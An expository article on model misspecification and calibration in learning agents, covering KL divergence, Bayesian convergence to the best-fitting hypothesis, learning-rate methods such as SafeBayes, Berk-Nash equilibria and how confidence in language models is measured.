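# Calibration and model misspecification in the beliefs of learned agents

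## What does it mean for an agent's model to be wrong and its confidence miscalibrated?

A learned agent is a system that predicts what it will observe, uses those predictions to choose actions, and revises them as observations arrive. A simple example is a weather service that issues a chance of rain each morning and adjusts its method to fit past days, and a more complicated one is a language model that browses the web to book a flight. Any such agent relies on an explicit or implicit model of its surroundings, which can differ systematically from the process that produces its observations. In statistics, a model that leaves out the true process is *misspecified*, and a forecaster whose predictions come true more or less often than its confidence implies is *miscalibrated*. The two faults have different causes, and an agent can have one without the other, though people often confuse them.

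### Models that leave out the truth

Suppose an agent watches a coin and tries to predict the next flip. The coin's shape, the thrower's thumb and the air all affect the result, and a probability distribution can summarise their combined effect. For a fair coin, the flips come up heads half the time and are independent of each other. That distribution is the *data-generating process*. It may depend on what the agent does. For example, a robot sees different things when it drives into a different room.

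The agent has no direct access to this distribution. It has a *hypothesis class*, the set of descriptions of the world that it can represent and give weight to. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, write Q for the true distribution and Q_θ for the hypotheses, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is correctly specified if Q is among the Q_θ and misspecified if it is not. In one of their examples, the coin is fair, but the agent can entertain only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the chance of heads. The model is misspecified because 0.5 is not among these values, and further flips will not add it.

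Many results about Bayesian learning exclude this situation by assuming *realizability*, which means that the truth is in the hypothesis class and the agent gives it more than zero probability at the start. Game theorists call the same property a grain of truth. The starting probability must be above zero because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the new observation, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero.

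Taken alone, misspecification is a yes-or-no matter, and a rather unforgiving one. An agent that can represent 0.501 but not 0.5 is misspecified, though nobody betting on the coin would notice. Measuring how wrong a hypothesis is takes one more idea. The *surprise* of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave it. With logarithms to base 2, rain costs a forecaster 1 bit of surprise after a forecast of 50%, about 3.3 bits after a forecast of 10%, and 0.15 bits after a forecast of 90%. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) of a hypothesis from the truth is the extra surprise per observation, on average, from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true distribution:

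KL(Q‖Q_θ) = the average, over data from Q, of log [ q(Y) / q_θ(Y) ]

where q and q_θ are the probabilities that the two distributions give to the observation Y. For a coin with true chance of heads p and a hypothesis θ, this works out as p log(p/θ) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−θ)).

If the agent with four hypotheses settles on 0.6, its log loss is 0.74 bits on each head and 1.32 on each tail, which averages to 1.03 bits a flip. Even a perfectly informed forecaster has a loss of 1 bit a flip on a fair coin, so the KL divergence is about 0.03 bits. The divergences for 0.3, 0.25 and 0.9 are 0.13, 0.21 and 0.74 bits. The *best-fitting hypothesis* is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth, which here is 0.6, even though it is false. KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places, so it is not a distance. Treating a fair coin as a 0.9 coin adds 0.74 bits of loss a flip, while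 treating a 0.9 coin as fair adds 0.53.

### Too little data, and actions never tried

An agent can hold false beliefs even when its hypothesis class includes the truth, often because it has seen too little data. For example, an agent that considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 will think heads is more likely than tails after seeing three heads in a row, even if the coin is fair. A few hundred more flips will correct this belief.

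A subtler cause of false beliefs is an action that the agent has never tried. A commuter might take the ring road every morning because he believes the bridge is always jammed. He may be able to consider every relevant possibility about bridge traffic, including the true one, that the bridge is clear. But his false belief survives because ten years of driving on the ring road give him no information about the bridge. Economists call this kind of steady state a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player acts optimally given beliefs that agree with everything the player observes, but beliefs about situations that never arise can be anything. Esponda and Pouzo stress that this need not involve misspecification, since the player's model of the game may be correct. A misspecified agent differs because a false theory may be its best available account even of the feedback it does receive.

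The remedy depends on why the agent is wrong. More of the same observations will correct an agent that has seen too little, while the commuter needs to drive over the bridge a few times. Neither remedy helps the agent with four hypotheses, which will be almost certain after a million flips that the chance of heads is 0.6.

### Confidence and the record

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains 30% of the time. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which average stated confidence exceeds the actual success rate. A forecaster who is 90% confident on average but right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

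Calibration is weak evidence that the model behind the forecasts is good. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) contrasts two weather forecasters. Forecaster A gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B says either 0% or 100% and is always right. If it rains on half of all days, both are calibrated, but A's forecasts are useless. Now suppose A learned to say 50% using a hypothesis class that treats each day as an independent flip of the same coin. In reality, wet days tend to follow wet days, so the truth is outside A's class. A is misspecified but calibrated, and will remain both as long as the climate doesn't change. But A is calibrated only on average over all days. After a wet day, it rains more than half the time, so A's 50% is too low.

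Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration cannot identify an expert, since a forecaster can always make its calibration error as small as it likes. They recommend the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probabilities and outcomes, which also depends on how well the forecasts distinguish one kind of day from another. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) similarly notes that a forecaster can achieve calibration online with a randomised strategy and no knowledge of the data-generating process.

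An agent can also be miscalibrated when its hypothesis class contains the truth. Suppose a learner considers every possible chance of heads and initially gives them all equal weight. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule leads it to predict heads with probability (h+1)/(n+2). After seeing three flips of a fair coin, it predicts that the next will land on the side it considers likelier. A quarter of the time, all three flips match and its confidence is 4/5. Otherwise, the split is two to one and its confidence is 3/5. On average, it is 65% confident but right 50% of the time, so it is overconfident by 15 points. After a hundred flips, its overconfidence falls to about 4 points.

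The error comes from the learner's starting weights, which treat heavily biased coins as just as likely as fair ones, when the coin it faces is fair. If someone picked coins at random with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same learner would be calibrated from the first flip. Realizability ensures only that the error will fade with enough data.

### What counts as a belief of a neural network

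The coin learner's probabilities can be read directly, but a language model has billions of numerical parameters and no list of beliefs among them, so anyone checking its calibration has to decide what to check. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who ascribe degrees of confidence to these models mean it literally, that such states plausibly exist although the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if they exist, the usual ways of measuring them may fail to track them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief, and acknowledge that perhaps nothing inside a model meets them. In practice, researchers use several kinds of evidence.

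One is *token probability*. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next piece, so an answer has a probability under the model. This probability depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before the answer. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a confidence rating. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the fuller prompt. This is probably partly because a token score measures how likely the model is to produce those exact words at that point, and many different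 wordings can follow a bare question. This cannot fully explain the difference, because changing the context also changed the ranking of the answers by score.

Another kind of evidence is *stated confidence*, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that in small models this number was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later choose, in a separate step, whether to commit the answer to a user or abstain. In four models that answered without reasoning first, the ratings usually predicted whether the model would commit better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities did not show this pattern in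 most cases, and they separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply. Kumaran found the same pattern in the stated confidence of four reasoning models. This evidence suggests that a stated confidence of 90% partly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

Behaviour is the remaining source of evidence about an agent's beliefs, and the oldest in the theory of belief. Someone who turns down good odds on rain presumably does not expect rain. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability captured all the information behind the decision, knowing the decision would not improve predictions of whether the patient was ill. It did improve them in all 16 pairings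 of model and medical task, even after the researchers adjusted the stated probabilities to match actual rates. The improvement was modest. Adding the decision cut the squared error of prediction by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, with wide margins of error. Yamin and colleagues distinguish two failures that look alike from outside. A model may report and act on a badly calibrated belief, or it may report a probability that does not drive its decisions.

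Stronger models give more consistent answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney-disease screening. Some prompts asked for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. They then tested whether a single inferred degree of belief per case could predict answers they had held back. It could for the most capable models, and simply asking for a probability captured over 90% of what the inferred number could predict. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet than when it described the same choice in terms of how bad each error would be. Such a model might state a probability of 60% and still refuse a bet at two-to-one odds, which is profitable on average at any probability above 33%. Smolin and Wilder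 note that risk aversion could also explain this. They also found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning it happened to write before answering, so some beliefs are specific to a single run of the model.

An agent may hold a correct belief and still not act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a maze drawn in text. They estimated its beliefs by asking it and by training simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal activations. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen move but made the move anyway. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its movements alone would have concluded that it could not see the wall. A claim that a network is overconfident must therefore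 specify which quantity was measured, and for weaker models the conclusion can depend on that choice.

### Why no real agent has an exact model

The designer of the agent with four hypotheses could have put 0.5 on the list. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that no design can make an agent's hypothesis class include the true world as a whole. The agent is part of the world it has to predict and is smaller than that world, so it cannot store an accurate, fully detailed copy of it. An exact model of the world would also have to contain an exact model of the agent, which would need to be as big as the whole agent. The true world is therefore not in the agent's hypothesis class, and realizability fails. Standard theories of rational choice avoid the problem by placing the agent outside its world, like a person playing a video game who can in principle hold every possible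 version of the game in mind.

An agent's model can be wrong even when its size is not a constraint. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build so as to refute it, so that no map can be right, however large. The same problem affects AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation that gives some weight to every computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a version that has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Because AIXI's choices are not computable, its own history lies outside its hypothesis class. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn an environment that simply echoes each action back. It is an open question whether the agent's own choices would ever produce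 a sequence of actions that causes this failure.

In theory, agents can hold correct hypotheses about themselves and each other if they have a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines with access to that same device. The oracle avoids paradox by answering randomly where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the construction to a new class of embedded agents. Wyeth and Hutter regard the approach as excellent, but with the serious limitation that the agent still needs unbounded computation, which leaves the problem of size unsolved.

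*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the size argument. It models the world as an unbounded computer with the same local rule everywhere, like the grid of cells in Conway's Game of Life, and the agent as a finite patch of that computer. The paper proves that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity, so there are patterns of input and output that it cannot produce. A larger agent has a higher limit but still has one. This conclusion is weaker than Demski and Garrabrant's because it shows that the agent cannot produce some behaviour, but not that any particular prediction must be wrong.

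The argument concerns the whole world in full detail, but an agent with a narrow task may need to model only a small piece of it. For a fair coin, a hypothesis class that includes a 0.5 chance of heads is adequate. Demski and Garrabrant qualify the argument further, noting that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Its description of the world would be correct, but its predictions would still be inaccurate. Bayesian theory has no ready account of such an agent, because it assumes that a believer knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

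Demski and Garrabrant warn that when an agent's hypotheses don't include the truth (a failure of realizability), its beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be uncalibrated, and its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be arbitrarily bad. These failures are not inevitable, as the forecaster who says 50% every day shows. The harm depends on which hypothesis the agent adopts in place of the true one.

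## What does a learner come to believe when the truth is outside its hypotheses?

A learner that updates by Bayes' rule usually becomes certain of the best-fitting hypothesis in its class, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Robert Berk proved this in 1966 for observations that don't depend on the learner's actions, so his theorem covers someone watching coin flips but not a robot choosing which room to enter. The theorem also has technical conditions that can fail in ordinary-looking problems.

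### Why the best-fitting hypothesis wins

The proof rests on the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. Take two hypotheses, A and B. Whenever an observation Y arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of A against B by q_A(Y)/q_B(Y), the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

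log(odds after t observations) = log(starting odds) + the sum over all t observations of log [ q_A(Y) / q_B(Y) ]

The average term in that sum approaches its expected value under the true distribution Q, which is KL(Q‖Q_B) − KL(Q‖Q_A). If A fits better than B, this difference is a positive number g, whether or not either hypothesis is true. The log odds then grow roughly as g times t, so the odds grow exponentially and the starting odds soon stop mattering.

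For the fair coin and the hypotheses 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the best hypothesis is 0.6 and the next best is 0.3. Their divergences from the truth differ by about 0.1 bits a flip. If the learner starts with equal belief in each, the expected log odds after 100 flips are nearly 10 bits, or about 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6 over 0.3. But about one run in seven has 44 heads or fewer, which leaves 0.3 ahead. After 1,000 flips, the chance that 0.3 is ahead is below one in two thousand, and belief eventually settles on 0.6.

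A class with infinitely many hypotheses needs extra assumptions, because the averages must be close to their expected values for all the hypotheses at once. To ensure this, Esponda and Pouzo assume, among other things, that the parameters form a closed and bounded set and that each observation's probability varies continuously with the parameter. The *prior*, the learner's starting probabilities, must also give some weight to every neighbourhood of the best-fitting hypotheses. Under these assumptions, the *posterior* probability (the probability after the learner has seen the data) of any closed set of hypotheses that excludes the best-fitting ones shrinks at roughly the rate e^(−ρt). Here ρ is the gap in KL divergence between the best hypothesis in that set and the best in the whole class.

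The learner with four hypotheses therefore remains overconfident by 10 points, however many flips it sees. It would pay a 10-cent fee per flip to bet a dollar on heads at even odds, and it would lose an average of 10 cents per flip.

### Ties and near-ties

Berk also showed what can happen when two hypotheses fit equally well. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.75 against 0.25 by three, and each tail divides them by three. If the learner starts with even odds, its later odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. Five more heads than tails gives odds of 243 to 1 in favour of 0.75, and five more tails than heads gives the same odds in favour of 0.25.

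With a fair coin, that lead is a random walk with no drift. It returns to zero infinitely often and eventually exceeds any given size in both directions. The learner's belief therefore keeps swinging between near-certainty in 0.75 and near-certainty in 0.25, and Esponda and Pouzo point out that no choice of prior prevents this. The learner is rarely in doubt, since after 10,000 flips the chance that the lead is below five in either direction is only about 4%. It almost always gives a probability of about 75% to whichever side is ahead, but that side comes up half the time. It is overconfident by about 25 percentage points, and more data does not reduce the error.

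An exact tie is a special case, but near-ties cause similar trouble for a long time. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.51, then 0.75 is the best-fitting hypothesis and the learner will eventually settle on it. After 2,500 flips, though, heads lead by 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so tails are still ahead in about one run in six. In most of those runs, the learner is practically certain of the worse hypothesis.

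### The guarantee that survives

Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee however wrong the hypotheses are. Suppose the learner predicts each observation with the average of its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current posterior probabilities. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability that the learner assigned to the whole sequence of data, and by Bayes' rule this equals the average of the hypotheses' probabilities for the sequence, weighted by the prior:

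M(data) = the sum over all θ of w_θ × Q_θ(data)

Here w_θ is the prior weight of hypothesis θ. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so M(data) is at least as large as any single term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns probabilities into total log loss:

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of θ + log(1/w_θ)

A learner with four equally weighted hypotheses never loses more than 2 bits more than the best of them, whatever the sequence of observations and wherever the data came from. Over 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.6 has an expected loss of about 1,029 bits, so the expected loss of a learner with that hypothesis among its four is at most about 1,031 bits.

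If the learner's hypothesis class contains the truth, its expected extra loss relative to the true distribution is finite over all time, so its predictions must approach the true probabilities. When the truth is outside the class, the guarantee only compares the learner with its own hypotheses, and it does not ensure calibration because those hypotheses may be badly calibrated themselves. In the example of the tied hypotheses, the learner's total loss stays within 1 bit of the better hypothesis's loss. But over 10,000 flips it loses about 12,000 bits, while a forecaster who always says 50% loses 10,000.

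The guarantee also covers only log loss. For some misspecified models, a learner with low log loss still does poorly by other measures, such as the squared error of its predictions.

### A regression that goes wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested Bayesian learning on linear regression, which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others plus random noise. In their simplest experiment, a simulated coin toss determines each data point. On heads, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The true relation between x and y is therefore a flat line at zero.

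The learner considers polynomial curves of every degree up to 50. The flat line at zero is in the simplest group of hypotheses, which has substantial prior weight. The learner's only mistake is to assume that the noise is equally large everywhere, when half the points have no noise. The flat line is still the best-fitting hypothesis and also gives the smallest squared error. But after 100 data points, the posterior's average prediction was a wiggly curve, far from zero over most of the range, even though the noiseless points lie exactly on the flat line.

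In the main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the curves with up to 50 separate variables, of which only four affected the outcome. Averaged over 30 runs, the learner's squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until roughly the hundredth data point. The learner was also overconfident, expecting much smaller errors than it made. It eventually recovered, but this took far longer with 100 candidate variables. When they made the noise constant, as the learner assumed, standard Bayes performed very well and the additional variables made almost no difference.

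The learner's eventual recovery agrees with Berk's theorem and its successors, which cover hypothesis classes of limited size. The delay suggests that with infinitely many variables the learner might never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem, but for regression the evidence comes from simulations. Grünwald and van Ommen call their set-up "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to find out whether real data behave this way.

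Part of the explanation is that misspecification makes the evidence noisier. Suppose the hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8 and the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6. After 50 flips, 0.2 fits the data at least as well as 0.8 about one time in ten. If the true chance were 0.8, this would almost never happen. A large class contains many bad hypotheses, and one of them is likely, by luck, to fit the data better than the hypothesis closest to the truth.

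An average of hypotheses can also behave unlike any of them. In the regression, the learner's averaged prediction had very little spread at x = 0, so its log loss on the noiseless points there was very low. At other values of x it did somewhat worse than the flat line. Since half the points are at zero, its total log loss was lower than that of the best single hypothesis, even though the centre of its predictions was wrong almost everywhere. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because low log loss corresponds to compressing the data into few bits. For any single hypothesis in this model, a log loss near the minimum implies a squared error near the minimum. This need not hold for averages of hypotheses, so a learner can do much better than the log-loss guarantee requires and still predict badly.

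### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to make the learner respond less to each observation. They raise the likelihood, meaning the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data, to a power η called the *learning rate*:

posterior probability of θ ∝ prior probability of θ × (likelihood of θ)^η

With η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. With η = 0.5, two coin flips count as much as one normally would.

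The right learning rate depends on the unknown truth, so an algorithm called SafeBayes selects it from the data. For each of a series of rates, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiments, SafeBayes predicts each data point from the points before it. It scores each prediction by the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, whereas standard Bayes would score the average of the hypotheses' predictions. It then selects the rate with the lowest total loss. A single hypothesis gains nothing from averaging, so the total is low only if most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that predict well on their own.

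In the main experiment with the wrong model, SafeBayes usually chose a rate close to 0.4. It needed about twice as much data to reach a given squared error as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry little information. With a correct model, it was slightly worse than standard Bayes in these experiments. The ordinary Bayesian method, which chooses the rate by how well the averaged predictions score, failed badly because hypercompression improves that score. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend keeping the rate at η = 1 if log loss is all that matters. SafeBayes is meant for tasks such as minimising squared error or estimating one's own accuracy.

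Later tests found narrower benefits. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, examined 95% credible regions, the ranges of parameter values to which a posterior gives 95% probability. Calibrated regions contain the right value in 95% of repeated data sets. In a linear regression where the noise depended strongly on one of the predictors, the SafeBayes regions did so in only 84 to 87%. A method that Martin had devised with a colleague reached 95 to 98%. It resamples the data and adjusts the learning rate until the regions have the intended coverage, which gave it an advantage in a test of coverage.

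Neither method worked well for a badly misspecified logistic regression. Wu and Martin wanted to estimate how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient is more likely than not to report that a treatment worked. In the worst case, the regions produced by all four methods they compared covered the right answer 73 to 75% of the time with 100 patients, but only 23 to 29% of the time with 400, because the regions narrowed around a wrong value. A learning rate mainly changes how spread out the posterior is and hardly moves its centre. Dropping the logistic model helped more. When Wu and Martin built the posterior directly from the number of patients that each threshold misclassified, the resampling method covered the right answer 93 to 97% of the time, though SafeBayes did so only 59 to 83% of the time. Grünwald and van Ommen accept, in the *Supplementary material* to the 2017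 version of their paper, that neither a learning rate nor SafeBayes can handle every kind of misspecification.

With plenty of data, the learning rate hardly affects predictions. In the coin examples, setting η to 0.4 multiplies every piece of evidence by 0.4. The learner with four hypotheses still becomes certain of 0.6, but takes about two and a half times as many flips. The learner with hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75 still swings between them forever, but needs a lead of 12 or 13, instead of five, to become as certain as before. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved more generally that once the posterior has concentrated around the best-fitting hypothesis, all learning rates within a fixed positive range give nearly identical predictions. If the best-fitting hypothesis is miscalibrated, those predictions will be miscalibrated too.

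This result is compatible with the regression experiments, where the damage occurred before the posterior had concentrated. McLatchie and colleagues agree that the learning rate can matter in small samples. It can therefore help a learner reach its best available hypothesis, but it cannot improve that hypothesis.

Statisticians have not settled how to choose the rate either. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that existing methods have different goals. In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) suggested comparing the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model and taking the lowest rate at which a statistical test detects no mismatch. They tried this on a model of how word meanings change over time. *When can a posterior predictive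 check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a standard Gaussian linear model, such a check cannot distinguish one rate from another, whatever the data.

### Learning the best mixture

The learner with hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75 could predict a fair coin perfectly by giving each hypothesis half the weight for ever. Bayes' rule makes it abandon that position after the first flip. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that holds the learner back in a different way:

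new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × the belief that Bayes' rule would give

The weight γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n at the nth observation. It has to shrink slowly enough that the learner keeps learning, and fast enough for the noise to average out. Psychologists proposed rules of this form in the 1960s to describe how people underreact to new information, which they regarded as a bias.

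Suppose the learner gives the 0.75 hypothesis a weight of 0.9, and so predicts heads with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule would move the weight to 0.96 after a head and to 0.75 after a tail. With a fair coin, these average 0.86, so on average the weight moves back towards one half. A Bayesian learner takes every step in full, and the random jumps never get smaller. If the learner instead takes only a fraction γ = 0.01 of each step, the weight moves to 0.9006 or 0.8985. Over many such steps the randomness mostly cancels, and the weight drifts towards one half, where the average change is zero. The learner then gives heads a 50% chance and is calibrated.

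Bervoets and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the learner's predictions converge to the mixture of its hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The proof requires that there are finitely many hypotheses and possible observations, that the observations are independent, and that every hypothesis gives each possible observation some probability. The average update always moves the belief towards mixtures with lower expected log loss. A belief could in principle get stuck after ruling out a hypothesis that the best mixture includes, and most of the proof shows that beliefs move away from such points. If some mixture equals the true distribution, the predictions converge to the truth. This therefore also happens for the learner with four hypotheses, since one part 0.3 and two parts 0.6 make 0.5.

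Lowering the learning rate does not achieve this. It scales down the log-likelihoods, but a steady advantage of any size still adds up to certainty. Bervoets and colleagues show that when one hypothesis fits best, a learner using the modified likelihood still ends up with all its belief on that hypothesis. Their own rule averages the probabilities directly, which limits how fast any of them can fall. With γ equal to 1/n, the weight on a useless hypothesis falls no faster than about 1/n, whereas under Bayes' rule it falls exponentially. A learner whose class contains the truth will still find it under their rule, but the same limit makes it slow to discard bad hypotheses.

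A Bayesian could reach the same predictions by adding every mixture to the hypothesis class. This is easy for a coin, where it means allowing every chance of heads between 0.25 and 0.75. For regression it would mean allowing noise of almost any shape, which Grünwald and van Ommen dismiss as impractical. The rule of Bervoets and colleagues needs only one weight for each original hypothesis, but their theorem does not cover the regression experiments because they have continuous outcomes and infinitely many hypotheses.

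A learner using this rule can predict well and still favor the wrong hypothesis. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world, in which a signal appears two-thirds of the time in the true state. If the learner mistakenly thinks the signal appears a tenth of the time in the true state and nine-tenths of the time in the other, Bayes' rule makes it certain of the wrong state. Their rule leaves it with a probability of 7/24 on the true state, which is better but still favors the wrong one. If the learner swaps the two figures, Bayes' rule makes it certain of the true state, while their rule leaves it at 17/24. In both cases, their rule predicts the signal's two-thirds frequency exactly.

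Mixing also cannot correct an error that all the hypotheses share. No mixture of 0.6 and 0.9 gives a 50% chance of heads, so a learner with only those two would still settle on 0.6. If every hypothesis treats the days as independent, every fixed mixture gives the same chance of rain after a wet day as after a dry one.

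## What happens when the agent's own actions supply its data?

An agent that acts has some control over what it observes, unlike a person watching a coin being tossed. A shop learns how many customers buy at the price it charges, and a chatbot learns how users rate the answers it gives. Berk's theorem does not apply here, because a change in the agent's behaviour can change which hypothesis fits best. The agent may end up acting on a hypothesis that fits the data only because of the agent's own behaviour.

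### Where the loop comes to rest

Suppose an agent takes each action a for a share σ(a) of the time. Every action has its own true distribution of results, Q(·|a), and every hypothesis θ predicts a distribution for it, Q_θ(·|a). The misfit of θ is its KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions that the agent takes:

K(σ, θ) = the sum over all actions a of σ(a) × KL( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) )

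With enough data, an agent that keeps to the mix σ will believe whichever hypothesis makes K smallest. That belief determines which actions look best, those actions produce new data, and the new data may favour a different hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the points at which this loop can stop. A mix of actions σ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if some belief meets two conditions:

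- every action in the mix is optimal given the belief
- the belief gives weight only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ)

Such an equilibrium exists under fairly mild conditions. If a Bayesian agent's behaviour converges, it converges to one of these equilibria, but convergence is not guaranteed.

The commuter who never tries the bridge is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium as well as a self-confirming one, because an action with σ(a) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. Esponda and Pouzo prove that when the hypothesis class contains the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, so the agent can be wrong only about actions it doesn't take. When the class excludes the truth, the agent can stay wrong about actions it takes regularly. It can also draw false conclusions about untried actions from the ones it takes, because the same parameter determines its predictions for both.

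### A worker who is never surprised

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the problem with a worker who overrates her own ability, a special case of a model by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack. Her output on any day is

output = (ability + effort) × return + noise

where the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. She never questions her estimate of her ability. The only thing she learns about is the return, which might depend on the quality of her tools or her team.

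Suppose her true ability is 1 but she believes it is 2, the true return to effort is 1, and her payoff is her output minus a²/2, where a is her effort. At the margin, another unit of effort adds the return to her output and adds a to the amount subtracted, so she chooses an effort equal to what she believes the return is. If she knew her true ability, she would choose an effort of 1, which would give her an average output of 2 and an average payoff of 1.5.

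Suppose she starts with the correct belief that the return is 1, and therefore chooses the best effort. Her output averages 2, but she believes her ability and effort add up to 3, so she expected an average of 3. She can explain the shortfall only by concluding that the return is lower than she thought, about 2/3. She cuts her effort from 1 to 2/3, and output falls to 1.67. She now believes her ability and effort add up to 2.67, so she divides output by that and concludes that the return is 0.625. If she works at each level long enough to learn what it yields, the next rounds bring her to 0.619 and then 0.618, where she stays. At an effort of a, the return that best fits her data is (1 + a)/(2 + a). She settles where this equals a, which gives a² + a = 1, and the positive solution is 0.618.

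At this point she expects an output of (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 = 1.618, and her actual output averages (1 + 0.618) × 1 = 1.618. She is also right about the size of the noise, so her 90% ranges contain her output on 90% of days. Her calibration is perfect, and on average she is no more surprised than someone who knows the truth. Yet she works too little and earns 1.43 after costs instead of 1.5. She began with the right belief about the return and the right effort, and learning made both worse. Heidhues and his colleagues showed that overconfidence can make learning self-defeating in this way.

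We also can't tell from her calibration how badly she misjudges her ability. If she believed her ability was 5, she would settle on an effort of 0.236 and earn 1.21, and her forecasts would again match her output exactly. Because she settles on a single level of effort and can freely adjust her estimate of the return, she can always find an estimate that fits.

In the steady state, her forecasts are wrong only for effort levels she doesn't choose. She thinks an effort of 1 would produce 1.85, but it would produce 2. In that sense she is in a self-confirming equilibrium, like the commuter, but experimenting would correct his mistake and not hers. Suppose she alternates between no effort and an effort of 1. Her output averages 1 on the idle days and 2 on the others. Under her model, these averages should be two and three times the return, but no single return fits both. The best-fitting return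 is 0.615, so even after a long experiment she goes back to almost the same effort as before. She could see from the record that her forecasts during the experiment were wrong at both levels, but none of her hypotheses could explain the errors.

### Choices that never settle

The worker settles on an effort level, but Esponda and Pouzo also discuss a monopolist, from a 1991 paper by Yaw Nyarko, whose choices never settle. It can charge a price of 2 or 10. At a price of 2 it sells 34 units on average, so its revenue averages 68. At 10 it sells 2 units on average, so its revenue averages 20. Because it has no costs, it should always charge 2.

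The monopolist believes that average sales equal α − β × price. The line through the two true averages has α = 42 and β = 4, but the monopolist considers only values of α between 33 and 40 and values of β between 3 and 3.5. If it keeps charging 2, the only line in its class that predicts the 34 sales it sees on average has α = 40 and β = 3. This line predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises its price. If it keeps charging 10, several lines correctly predict average sales of 2. These lines predict between 27 and 30 sales at a price of 2, for a revenue of 54 to 60, so the monopolist cuts its price again.

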